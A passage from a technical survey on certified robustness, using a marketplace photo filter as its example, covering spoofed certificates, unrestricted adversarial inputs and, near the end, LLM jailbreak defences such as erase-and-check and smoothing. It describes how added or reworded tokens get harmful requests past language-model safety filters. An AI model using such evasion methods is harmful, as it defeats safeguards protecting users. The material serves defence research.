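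For 39% of the invalid photos, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. So ε*(x) seems to be below the standard radius for about 280 photos, or nearly 3% of the 10,000 in the test set. The other invalid photos were ambiguous, which doesn't count as a new label under the definition above. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that average human accuracy on all the attacked photos would be about 90%, assuming that people correctly label every photo the network labeled correctly.

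The study had only three human raters, all members of the research team, with GPT-4 as a fourth. It also searched only for images that fool a network, so it may have missed other edits that change the label. Still, the problem affects 3% of photos at a radius most researchers treat as harmless, so a claim that allows one error in 100,000 uploads must account for it.

The margins are wider for full-size photos. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find changes of ℓ2 size 30 to photos of 224 by 224 pixels from nine broad animal categories. They showed each altered photo to people for a fifth of a second, and about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When they chose changes to make a photo look like a particular category, people picked that category 60% of the time,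 compared with 11% by chance. Showing the photos for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

So for most of these photos ε*(x) is at most 30. The radii that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet, from 0.5 to 3.0, are at most a tenth of that. Smoothing on full-size photos is therefore currently much more likely to cover too few changes than too many. This is less reassuring for fine distinctions than for telling a dog from a frog. A permitted toy gun and a prohibited real one, for example, may differ in the colour of the muzzle.

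The study also shows that a weak search method can overestimate ε*(x). A better method found changes within a radius of 30 that alter people's answers. Random changes of size 30 and changes suggested by an ordinary network leave the answers stable, so tests using only those changes would have made that radius look safe.

### What changing the norm costs

A certificate in one norm gives some guarantee in every other norm, but often a very small one. Suppose the company has an ℓ2 certificate of radius r for an image with d numbers. If the seller changes each number by up to t, the image moves an ℓ2 distance of at most t·√d, so the certificate guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d.

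For a 224 by 224 colour photo, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about a third of a brightness step, as mentioned earlier. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so this ℓ∞ guarantee covers no altered file. The ℓ2 ball does contain altered files. For example, the seller can change about 16,000 of the numbers, or one in nine, by a single step each and stay within it.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate also gives a weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate of eight steps guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because the seller can leave the ℓ∞ ball by changing one number by nine steps.

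| Certificate for a 224 by 224 colour photo | Guarantee in the other norm |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ∞: 0.33 brightness steps |
| ℓ2 radius 3.0 | ℓ∞: 2.0 brightness steps |
| ℓ2 radius 12.2 | ℓ∞: 8 brightness steps |
| ℓ∞ radius of 8 brightness steps | ℓ2: 0.03 |

To cover the usual eight steps with an ℓ2 certificate, the company would need a radius of 12.2, four times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results. For a 32 by 32 photo, a radius of 1.7 would be enough.

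Cullen and colleagues give the general rule that an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of r times the smaller of 1 and d^(1/q − 1/p). The rule uses no information about the network, so the true ℓq radius may be larger, but the company would need a separate proof to know. They also warn that a mismatch between the certified norm and the one the attacker uses can create an unfounded sense of security, and they recommend optimising certificates for the threat at hand. If a seller can crop or rotate the picture, a norm may not be the right way to describe that threat.

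### Ways to justify a radius

The most direct evidence for choosing a radius comes from people, but its usefulness depends on what they are asked. Many studies test whether people notice a change. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for instance, 330 people judged whether bird photos had been altered by one, two, four or eight brightness steps. A radius at which nobody notices a change is a cautious choice for preserving labels. But it provides little evidence of how far a seller might alter a photo, because the seller doesn't need to hide the alteration. No moderator sees an accepted photo, and buyers only have to recognise the goods. For the marketplace, it is therefore better to ask people what the photo shows.

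*Limits on the attacker.* Sometimes the situation restricts what an attacker can do. If an attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign, a natural perturbation set is every change confined to a patch the size of the sticker. Our seller, however, controls every pixel in the uploaded file. The company could require a certain format or resolution, but that would not limit how far the upload can be from the original photo, which the company never sees.

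A larger radius may not make attacks harder to carry out or easier to detect. Cullen and colleagues describe the size of the ball as a proxy for both, but also question it. Rotating a photo, for example, can move it far from the original in any norm, yet it takes a second and looks innocent. Cullen and colleagues also note that an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to guide the search for an attack. For the seller, the real cost of heavily disguising a photo is probably lost sales, which the marketplace could measure directly by testing how well photos sell when disguised.

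*Learned distances.* A neural network can estimate how similar two images look to people. DreamSim, one of the best-known such measures, was trained on a large set of human similarity judgements. These measures can distinguish between changes that a norm treats as equal. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet photos when the change to each pixel is capped and when it is not. The capped attacks stayed closer to the originals by learned measures and were still highly effective. The paper cautions that this does not directly show that people would find them harder to detect.

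Learned distances are neural networks, so they can be attacked too. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that DreamSim and an older measure, LPIPS, are both vulnerable to adversarial changes. An attacker could therefore look for an image that the measure places close to the original but that looks different to a person. One answer is LipSim, a network trained to imitate DreamSim, whose Lipschitz constant of 1 gives it certificates of its own. Such certificates cannot show whether the measured distance matches human judgement.

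*Radii for each class or input.* If some classes are easier to cross than others, the company could use a smaller radius for those. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, go further and let the set depend on both the photo and the direction of the change. Their measure, projected displacement, works as follows:

1. Take the photo x and up to 50 representative training images from every other class.
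2. Draw a line from x to each of these images. Moving along it far enough must change the label, so they call its direction unsafe.
3. For a change δ, compute how far it moves x along each line, as a fraction of half the line's length.
4. The largest of these fractions is the threat of δ. The perturbation set contains every change with a threat of at most 1.

They use half the length because an image may already show the other class well before it reaches the end of the line.

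On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues compared 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, with edits that turn one photo into another of a different class. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the class-changing edits also excluded many harmless corruptions. One photo of a rose hip kept its label under blur, noise and added colour saturation, even though the largest pixel change was 240 steps. Projected displacement and DreamSim each separated most of the harmless corruptions from the class-changing edits.

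But replacing a whole photo is an easy case to detect. The experiment does not test the pineapple or the subtle edits of Gaziv and colleagues, which can change the label without moving far towards any particular training image. Projected displacement may rate those changes as harmless. The measure also requires the label of x to determine which training images belong to other classes. A live upload has no label, so the company would have to use the filter's own prediction.

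The measure specifies a threat, and Muthukumar and colleagues use it to test networks with attacks, but they don't offer certificates for it. Certificates would be hard to obtain because a change that points away from all the chosen images has zero threat at any size, so the set of changes to certify is enormous.

Other researchers certify regions that vary in shape. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses smoothing with more noise in some directions than in others, and compares it with methods that adapt the noise to each input. It reports how many test inputs each method certifies at each region size. A method tuned for that measure will extend the region where the network is stable, but the human label may not be stable there.

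None of these methods gives the marketplace a radius it can simply adopt, but the marketplace can collect evidence for both assumptions. To see whether sellers stay inside the ball, it could ask moderators for disguised photos they have caught, reconstruct the originals where possible and measure the distances. This will miss the disguises that worked. To check the labels, it could give people an image editor that enforces the radius, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and have them try to turn accepted photos into photos of prohibited goods. If they succeed, the radius is too large for photos of that kind, but it may still be too large if they fail, because a better search might find what they missed.

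## Certificates computed on inputs that may already be manipulated

Once the company has chosen a perturbation set and a radius, it can compute certificates offline, before deployment, on labeled test photos that nobody has tampered with. It can also compute them online, for every upload as it arrives, but then it doesn't know the photo's label or whether a seller has already altered it.

The two uses center the ball on different inputs. Let x be the base input, the seller's unmodified photo, and let z be the photo the company receives. An offline certificate covers a ball around x, which contains everything the seller could turn x into with a small enough change. An online certificate covers a ball around z, a photo that the seller chose.

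### What an online certificate guarantees

Suppose that z has a certificate at radius r and that the seller moved the photo by less than r. Then:

1. The distance from z to x is the same as the distance from x to z, so x lies inside the ball around z.
2. The prediction is constant in that ball, so f(x) = f(z).

The filter therefore gives the upload the same answer that it would have given the original, which the company never sees.

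Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard way to use this, which is to trust the prediction if the received input has a certificate and abstain otherwise. The marketplace would publish a photo automatically only if the filter's answer is "accept" and that answer has a certificate at r, and would send everything else to a moderator. Flagged photos go to a moderator anyway, so they don't need certificates.

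Under this rule, if the filter would flag the unmodified photo, no change smaller than r gets it published automatically. This holds even if the unmodified photo has no certificate. If that photo is barely on the "flag" side of the boundary, a tiny change will switch the answer to "accept", but the altered photo will also be close to the boundary, so it will get no certificate at r.

If the base input does have a certified radius R, the seller has to move the photo by at least R + r. The filter flags every image in the ball around x and accepts every image in the ball around z, so the two balls cannot overlap.

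With randomized smoothing, the guarantee also depends on when the company draws the noise. The confidence parameter limits the risk of a false certificate for a photo that the seller chose before the company drew the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume that every query gets fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict. A seller who knew the noise in advance could search for a photo that would receive a false certificate with that particular sample.

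The rule creates a lot of human work. In the ImageNet test at radius 0.14 described earlier, about 30% of the photos received no certificate. If the marketplace's filter did no better, about 300,000 of its one million daily uploads would lack a certificate, and nearly all of those would be harmless.

### Changes that only go one way

The first step of the derivation relied on distance being symmetric, which is not true for some kinds of changes. Suppose the marketplace also screens listing titles, and sellers try to get past the screen by inserting up to two extra words. The company receives the longer title and can get back to the original only by deleting words.

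Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set that an online certificate must cover the inverse ball:

B⁻¹(z) = all inputs x for which z is in B(x)

For a norm ball, this set is the same ball. For insertions, it is the set of titles that deletions can produce from z. A certificate for z against further insertions would be a valid proof about titles nobody has sent, but it would not cover the seller's original title.

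The inverse set can be much easier to check than the original. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, inserting two words into a ten-word title can produce about 165 billion different titles. Deleting one or two words from a ten-word title produces at most 55, so the company can run its text filter on all of them.

The question of whether the true label stays the same also applies in reverse, from the received title back to the possible original. If the filter flags "hunting knife", the received title "hunting knife sharpener" gets no certificate. This is right if a knife seller added "sharpener" as a disguise, but it also makes an honest seller of sharpeners wait for the moderator.

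A company can restore the symmetry by certifying against insertions, deletions and substitutions together, since another of these edits can undo each one. Zargarbashi and colleagues used a certificate of this kind on 7,600 news texts with four possible topics. It covered 89.3% of the texts at one edit, 61.8% at three and 14.6% at five. Part of this loss comes from guarding against deletions and substitutions, which a seller who only inserts words never makes.

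### Wrong certificates without an attacker

An online certificate links the prediction for z to the prediction for x, but the prediction for x may be wrong. The gap between the certified ratio and the certified accuracy is the fraction of inputs that get a certificate for a wrong prediction.

The table gives both figures from Zargarbashi and colleagues for unattacked ImageNet photos, with smoothing at σ = 0.5. The last column is the difference between the two figures as a share of the certified photos.

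| Network | Radius | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy | Certified photos with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.08% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.91% | 53.61% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.65% | 47.62% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 45.54% | 41.12% | 10% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 78.96% | 55.23% | 30% |
| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 68.44% | 51.60% | 25% |
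| Vision transformer | 0.75 | 59.77% | 48.19% | 19% |

The one-in-five figure in the first row, mentioned earlier, comes from about 2,000 photos, so its sampling error is only around one percentage point.

A second network removes the noise from each photo before the vision transformer classifies it. At radius 0.25, this combination certifies 14 percentage points more photos than the ResNet, but only 1.6 points more with the right label. Almost all of the gain is photos certified with the wrong label. On live uploads, which have no labels, a company can compute only the certified ratio, the share of photos certified with any label, right or wrong. If it chose its filter by that ratio, it would pick the one that more often certifies a wrong label.

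ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them easy to confuse, so these error rates don't carry over to a filter with two classes. On the news texts, only about 5% of the certificates at one edit were for a wrong topic. For the marketplace, the relevant number is the share of undisguised prohibited photos that get a certified "accept". The operator's claim allows ten accepted photos a day. If sellers upload 5,000 undisguised photos of prohibited goods a day, that share can be at most 0.2%, even without any attacks.

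### Spoofed certificates

If the filter does flag the base input, a seller who moves the photo by more than R + r may reach a region where the filter outputs "accept" with a large margin. The photo then gets a spoofed certificate, which is mathematically valid but belongs to a wrong prediction. Two studies show that this is possible with photos that still look natural.

*Breaking certified defenses* introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes changes to an image that are large in norm but smooth and without strong shifts in colour. In the paper's opening example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier mislabels an altered photo and certifies the wrong label at a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the unmodified photo.

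The paper compares average radii for unmodified and attacked photos at several noise levels:

| Photos | Noise level σ | Unmodified | Spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

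The paper describes the spoofed radii as larger on average, but the average is larger in only five of the table's seven rows. On ImageNet, the attack was limited to ten target classes to save computation, and a wider search might have found larger radii.

The same attack also works against certificates from bound propagation. The study tested 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification at an ℓ∞ radius of eight brightness steps. The networks gave correct, certified answers on about 28% of unmodified photos and wrong, certified answers on about 33% of attacked photos.

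The Shadow Attack changes a photo enough that a person comparing it with the original might notice. Six years later, Vo, Haq and colleagues tested whether smaller changes would also work, in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only selected parts of the photo. They tested it on ImageNet against three defences: a smoothed ResNet-50, a smoothed ensemble of three such networks, and DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before a transformer classifies the result. For each combination of model and noise level, they took 100 photos that the defence classified correctly and limited the change to an ℓ2 size between 2 and 10.

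Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a misclassification for nearly all the photos, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker had to reach one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert succeeded on between 30% and 100% of the photos, depending on the size of the change. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the strongest of the three defences. More noise lowered success rates in some settings, including attacks on the ensemble at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 that had to reach a particular class.

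In one of their examples, the original photo had a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong class with a change of size 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of size 4. Both changes are larger than the minimum of R + r (1.54 and 1.63, respectively), so neither contradicts a certificate. A change of size 4 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photo would alter each number by less than three brightness steps, though GhostCert concentrates it in a smaller area. Size 4 is also far below the size of 30 at which Gaziv and colleagues could change what people saw, so the true label has probably stayed the same.

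For attacks where any wrong class would do, Vo and colleagues counted every misclassification as a success, however small the radius, and averaged the spoofed radii over the successes. A company that requires a fixed radius would therefore accept fewer of the attacked photos than the reported success rates suggest. The attacker in their experiments also knows the model's parameters and the noise level, whereas our seller sees only whether a photo gets published.

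Vo and colleagues also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers saw pairs of attacked photos, one made with GhostCert and one with the Shadow Attack, and chose the one that looked more natural. They picked GhostCert 74% of the time at size 2, and between 58% and 69% of the time at the larger sizes. This supports the claim that GhostCert's photos look more natural, but because the workers compared two altered photos, it doesn't establish that people would fail to notice the alteration. Our seller doesn't need the alteration to go unnoticed, as long as buyers recognise the goods.

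Attempts that failed to spoof a certificate often made the classifier abstain instead. Against the single ResNet at σ = 0.5, changes of size 2 aimed at a particular class caused abstentions on 84% of the photos. Abstentions wouldn't get a prohibited photo published under the marketplace's rule, but a group of sellers could use them to overload the moderators.

### Proofs that a whole region is adversarial

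An attacker can also use verification tools to build the attack. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) starts from ordinary adversarial examples and looks for a connected region around them in which a verifier can prove that every image gets the same wrong label. The proof works like a robustness certificate, but for an incorrect prediction.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the regions found for changes in pixel brightness contained about 10^573 images and took about two minutes to compute. The regions for geometric changes such as rotation contained about 10^599 images and took about 20 minutes. Both counts are small compared with the more than 10^1400 images, calculated earlier, that lie within one brightness step of a single CIFAR-10 photo. Still, an attacker with such a region no longer depends on one exact image, which a little noise or a change of file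 format might spoil.

Dimitrov and colleagues measure the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the attacked input, with a larger radius meaning a stronger attack. By this measure, their regions gave much stronger attacks than the individual examples used to build the regions.

### Can a small radius serve as a warning?

Both spoofing studies stress that their attacks do not invalidate any certificate. A certificate for z shows that z did not come from a differently classified image within the stated radius, and this holds for every spoofed photo. The certificate is not evidence that the label is right or that nobody has altered the photo, and Cullen and colleagues also warn against reading it that way.

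Radii would still be useful if attacked photos tended to have small ones. They might, because an attacker who wants to change a photo as little as possible will stop soon after crossing the boundary. Cullen and colleagues accept that a company might use radii to rank its inputs by risk, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing.

The radius helps identify ordinary errors. In the ResNet rows above, 20% of the photos certified at 0.14 get wrong labels, compared with 10% of those certified at 0.75. It is much weaker evidence about attacks. On CIFAR-10, the spoofed photos had the larger average radius at every noise level, so a rule of distrusting small radii would have favoured them. Training the network on attacks against the smoothed classifier did not reverse this. At σ = 0.5, the average radius for unmodified photos rose from 0.47 to 0.60, but the spoofed photos still averaged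 0.65.

The Shadow Attack results on ImageNet are the most favourable case. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.61 for unmodified photos and 0.38 for spoofed ones, with standard deviations of about 0.2. If both sets of radii were roughly normal, rejecting every photo with a radius below 0.5 would stop about three quarters of the spoofed photos, but also about three in ten of the unmodified ones. GhostCert later produced radii close to or above those of the original photos on the same kind of network at the same noise level, so a threshold tuned to Shadow Attack would have failed against it.

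Demanding a larger radius provably raises the minimum distance R + r. But in the example above, GhostCert moved the photo by 4 when the minimum was 1.63, so the minimum could more than double without ruling out a change of that size. Each increase in the required radius also leaves more honest uploads without certificates.

Cullen and colleagues agree that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they expect companies that hear the word "guarantee" to neglect their other defences. They think a missing certificate is the only reliable signal a company can act on. For the marketplace, a missing certificate would be a reason to have a person look at the photo, but only weak evidence of an attack. If 1,000 disguised photos a day joined the 300,000 harmless uploads without a certificate, a moderator would find about one disguised photo in every 300 checked.

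## Adversarial inputs far from any natural example

The attacks described so far mostly start from an existing photo and alter it. Our seller has the goods in a warehouse, so it is simpler to take new photos of them from behind, half out of a box, under a coloured lamp or on a patterned carpet, and keep whichever one the filter accepts, as long as buyers can recognise the goods. Such a photo has no original from which to measure a distance. It is an unrestricted adversarial input, meaning any input built to be misclassified, with no requirement that it lie near a natural one.

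### What real attackers are free to do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules. The attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it by at most a small distance in some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. They found none. They sorted attackers by how much freedom they have:

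| Attacker's freedom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | Illegally streaming a boxing match after cropping it or filming it off a screen |
| Non-suspicious input | Make any input that looks genuine to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
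| Content-constrained input | Make any input that carries certain content | Spam sent as an image, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Make any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The seller belongs in the fourth row, since any recognisable picture of the goods is enough. As with the boxing match, the viewers are on the attacker's side and will tolerate obvious changes.

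Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker would bother with a subtle change when cruder methods work. Papers on small perturbations often give the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which works every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

The crudest attack on a classifier is what the paper calls the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered examples until the model gets one wrong. Many defences, including randomized smoothing, make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily and use them repeatedly. On this view, a defence that somewhat lowers accuracy on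 unaltered inputs can be worthwhile if attackers are common enough. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Demonstrations

Gilmer and colleagues tried two simple attacks on the MNIST network that was then best defended against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The first altered only the background, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The second drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the network and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

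Rotating or shifting the whole picture, which is a large change under the usual norms, can also fool a classifier. Researchers have fooled classifiers with physical objects, such as stickers on stop signs and patterned spectacle frames.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018), the attacker needs no starting image. The method uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to turn a list of random numbers z and a class y into a new image g(z, y) of that class. The attack has three steps:

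1. Choose a class and a random z.
2. Adjust z until the target classifier gives the image a wrong class, while a separate classifier still recognises the intended one. A penalty keeps z near its starting value, so that different starts give different images.
3. Ask five people what the image shows and take the majority answer.

Song and colleagues made 1,000 images per digit against each of two certified MNIST networks. The first was the small network from the first section, with a certified error limit of 35%, and the second had a limit of 5.8%. All the images fooled their target network by construction. People confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against the first network and 88.8% of those made against the second.

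These success rates cannot be compared directly with the certified limits, because they are shares of newly made images that people accepted, while the limits concern small changes to existing digits. Song and colleagues say they haven't broken the certificates, because the certificates assume a different kind of attacker.

The attack uses the target's parameters, which our seller doesn't have, but the images transferred to some extent. A version with a little added noise, built against a different network, reduced the accuracy of the stronger certified network from 98.2% to 63.0%.

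*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest to test defences against attackers with this much freedom. Each defence has to tell birds from bicycles and may abstain. Attackers get its code and parameters and may submit any image. They break the defence with a single image if all the human judges agree on what it shows and the defence confidently gives the other answer. To stop a defence from always abstaining, the rules require it to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize pool.

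The marketplace could run a similar contest, with moderators checking the photos on which its filter abstains. If the filter abstained on 20% of uploads, they would have 200,000 photos a day to check. Also, 90 days without a successful attack is evidence only about the teams that tried, each limited to ten attacks a day.

Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which works with laser-scanner images, attributes the switch to the better images these models produce. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), the attacker nudges the image at every step to push the target model towards the wrong label.

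The word "unrestricted" is also now used more loosely. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) requires the adversarial image to be "naturally similar" to a clean one. Its attack is therefore a content-preserving change in the table above, so its results are weaker evidence about a seller who takes new photos.

### Certificates for other sets of images

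Ideally, the marketplace's perturbation set would contain every image that people would recognise as showing prohibited goods. A certificate for that set would prove that the filter never misses such an image. But, as explained earlier, defining that set is as hard as the classification task itself. Researchers therefore certify smaller sets that they can describe exactly, and each choice of set adds a premise about the attacker.

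A defense that covers a smaller set of inputs can still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam detector built to withstand deliberate misspellings, because spammers were using that trick at the time.

#### Geometric and other transformations

A rotated photo depends on the original and one number, the angle. To certify a range of angles, a tool can split the range into small pieces, compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within a piece, and pass these intervals to bound propagation. The same method works for shifts, zooms and changes of brightness.

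The two-pixel filter from earlier shows how much this can add. If the seller dims the photo (0.5, 0.3) by a factor a, it becomes (0.5a, 0.3a) and the margin is 0.6a, so the filter flags it at every brightness above zero. At a = 0.35, the first pixel has moved by 0.325, which puts the photo outside the largest ball that any norm certificate could cover. The label problem remains, because below a = 1/3 the second pixel drops under 0.1 and the judges call the photo permitted, while the filter still provably flags it.

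Randomized smoothing can rotate the image by random angles instead of adding random noise to its pixels. Rotating by two angles in turn is the same as rotating once by their sum, so the earlier radius formula applies to the angle. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a lower limit of 0.989 on the share of "flag" answers, the certificate covers rotations of up to 22.9 degrees in either direction. A full proof must also allow for rounding, because rotating a grid of pixels twice doesn't give exactly the same values as rotating it once.

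The new premise is that sellers use only the listed transformations, within the certified ranges. The list includes rotating the photo but not turning the object in front of the camera, because that reveals surfaces not visible in the first photo. Cropping is a particular problem for online certificates. Unlike a rotation, it can't be reversed, because the cropped upload could have come from any picture that contains it.

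#### Patches

A patch certificate covers any change confined to one region of limited size. In one method, the filter classifies the photo from one narrow vertical slit at a time and casts one vote for each slit position. A photo 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes if the slit wraps around the edge. If the slit is 20 pixels wide, a patch 40 pixels wide can touch it in at most 40 + 20 − 1 = 59 positions. So if at least 172 votes are "flag" before the attack, at least 113 still are afterward, which is a majority.

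The patch may contain anything, so the certificate needs no limit on how much each pixel changes. It assumes that everything outside the patch stays unchanged, which may hold for the sticker on a road sign but not for our seller's uploads. The method also has to recognise the goods from a strip 20 pixels wide, which is likely to reduce accuracy.

#### Latent spaces

The possible values of a generative model's input z form its latent space. Nearby values of z tend to give related images, which may differ in pose, lighting or background. A developer can treat the generator g and the filter f as one network and certify that f(g(z, y)) is "flag" for every z within some distance of a starting point. The certificate then covers images that are far apart in pixels.

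Here the certificate depends on the generator in two ways:

- *It must be able to produce the photos sellers take.* A generator that has never seen goods half out of a box may produce no such image, and then the certificate covers none.
- *Its images must show what they are supposed to show.* In the MNIST experiment, people rejected between 11% and 13% of the images that had fooled the classifiers.

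To certify a live upload, the company would also have to find a z that reproduces the photo exactly, and usually none exists. A certificate for the closest generated image would not apply to the upload.

### Erase-and-check

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often have a filter meant to reject harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get past the filter by adding text to a request or rewording it.

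*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure called erase-and-check, which certifies a filter against added tokens (words or pieces of words). For tokens added at the end, it works like this:

1. Run the filter on the whole request.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the request if the filter flagged any of these versions.

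Suppose the filter flags a request P and the attacker adds up to d tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is P itself, so the procedure rejects the longer request, whatever the added tokens are. The procedure therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the filter catches when there is no attack.

Kumar and colleagues measured this share on a standard set of harmful requests. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 requests, and a smaller trained classifier, DistilBERT, caught all 120 in its test. These shares are also the certified accuracies for every d.

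The shortened versions are the inverse set from the previous section, but they don't all need to get the same answer, because one "harmful" is enough. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same versions, which could certify at most d/2 added tokens. Their rule does better because it gives no guarantee for harmless requests that somebody tries to make look harmful, which few users would want to do.

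The procedure also causes more false alarms and requires more computation. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the two filters still accepted about 97% and 98% of harmless requests. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, DistilBERT could check blocks of up to 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds per request. If the inserted tokens may be scattered, the procedure has to try every combination. On requests of at most 33 tokens, checking took 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. A request of 200 tokens has about 82 billion combinations of six.

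The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, because the new text no longer contains P. Suppose the marketplace's title screen flags "hunting knife" but not "blade for dressing game". No deletion turns the second title into the first. The certificate for "hunting knife" still holds, but the reworded title is a new base input, and whether the screen catches it depends only on the screen's ordinary accuracy.

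### Newer certificates for text

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the set of covered inputs in several ways. The simplest is to allow edits other than additions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much a classifier's scores can change with each insertion, deletion or substitution. The certificate takes a single run of the network, but on a collection of news texts the verified accuracy was only 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

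Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, adapt randomized smoothing. Their filter judges a request many times, each time seeing only k randomly chosen tokens out of N, and takes the majority answer. The application's own instructions stay visible, on the premise that attackers can't change them. If the attacker replaces R tokens, the chance that a random selection misses all of them is

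P0 = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Let pA and pB be the shares of votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. Only selections that contain a replaced token can change their vote, and each changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up. The lead pA − pB must therefore exceed 2·(1 − P0).

The paper prints a weaker condition, pA − pB > 1 − 2·P0, which isn't enough. Suppose a title has three words, with one visible at a time, and two of them produce "flag" while the third produces "accept". The lead is 1/3 and P0 is 2/3, so the printed condition certifies the title against one replacement. But a seller can make the vote two to one for "accept" by replacing one of the two words that produce "flag".

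For a request of 50 tokens with five visible at a time, the correct condition can certify at most six replacements, even if every vote agrees at the start. Many rewordings change more tokens than that. Cheng and colleagues also report that their defence cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 84.2% to 1.2% in tests, but this result doesn't depend on the certificate.

Another approach is to certify changes that preserve meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) substitutes synonyms at random and measures its radius in changed words. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) checks every edit on a finite list of harmless ones, such as synonyms and changes from active to passive voice. It also lists edits that change the meaning, such as adding "not", and checks that they move the model's internal representation of the text further than the harmless edits do. This addresses both sides of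 the radius problem, since the model should respond to some changes and not to others. But it adds the assumption that the lists are complete, and an attacker can use a rewording that isn't on them.

SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a request and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. For instance, if each changed copy has an 80% chance of not triggering a harmful answer, there is a 99.4% chance that at least half of ten copies are safe. But to calculate the probability for each copy, the proof assumes that an attack stops working once k of its characters have changed.

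*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because attack success rates fall gradually. It assumes instead that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, estimated from two known attack methods. This is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on future attacks being as fragile as those two. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis for evaluating any defence in this family.

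Some researchers study rewording without certifying robustness to it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses one language model to rephrase texts and another to check that the meaning is unchanged, then uses the results to test and train safety filters.

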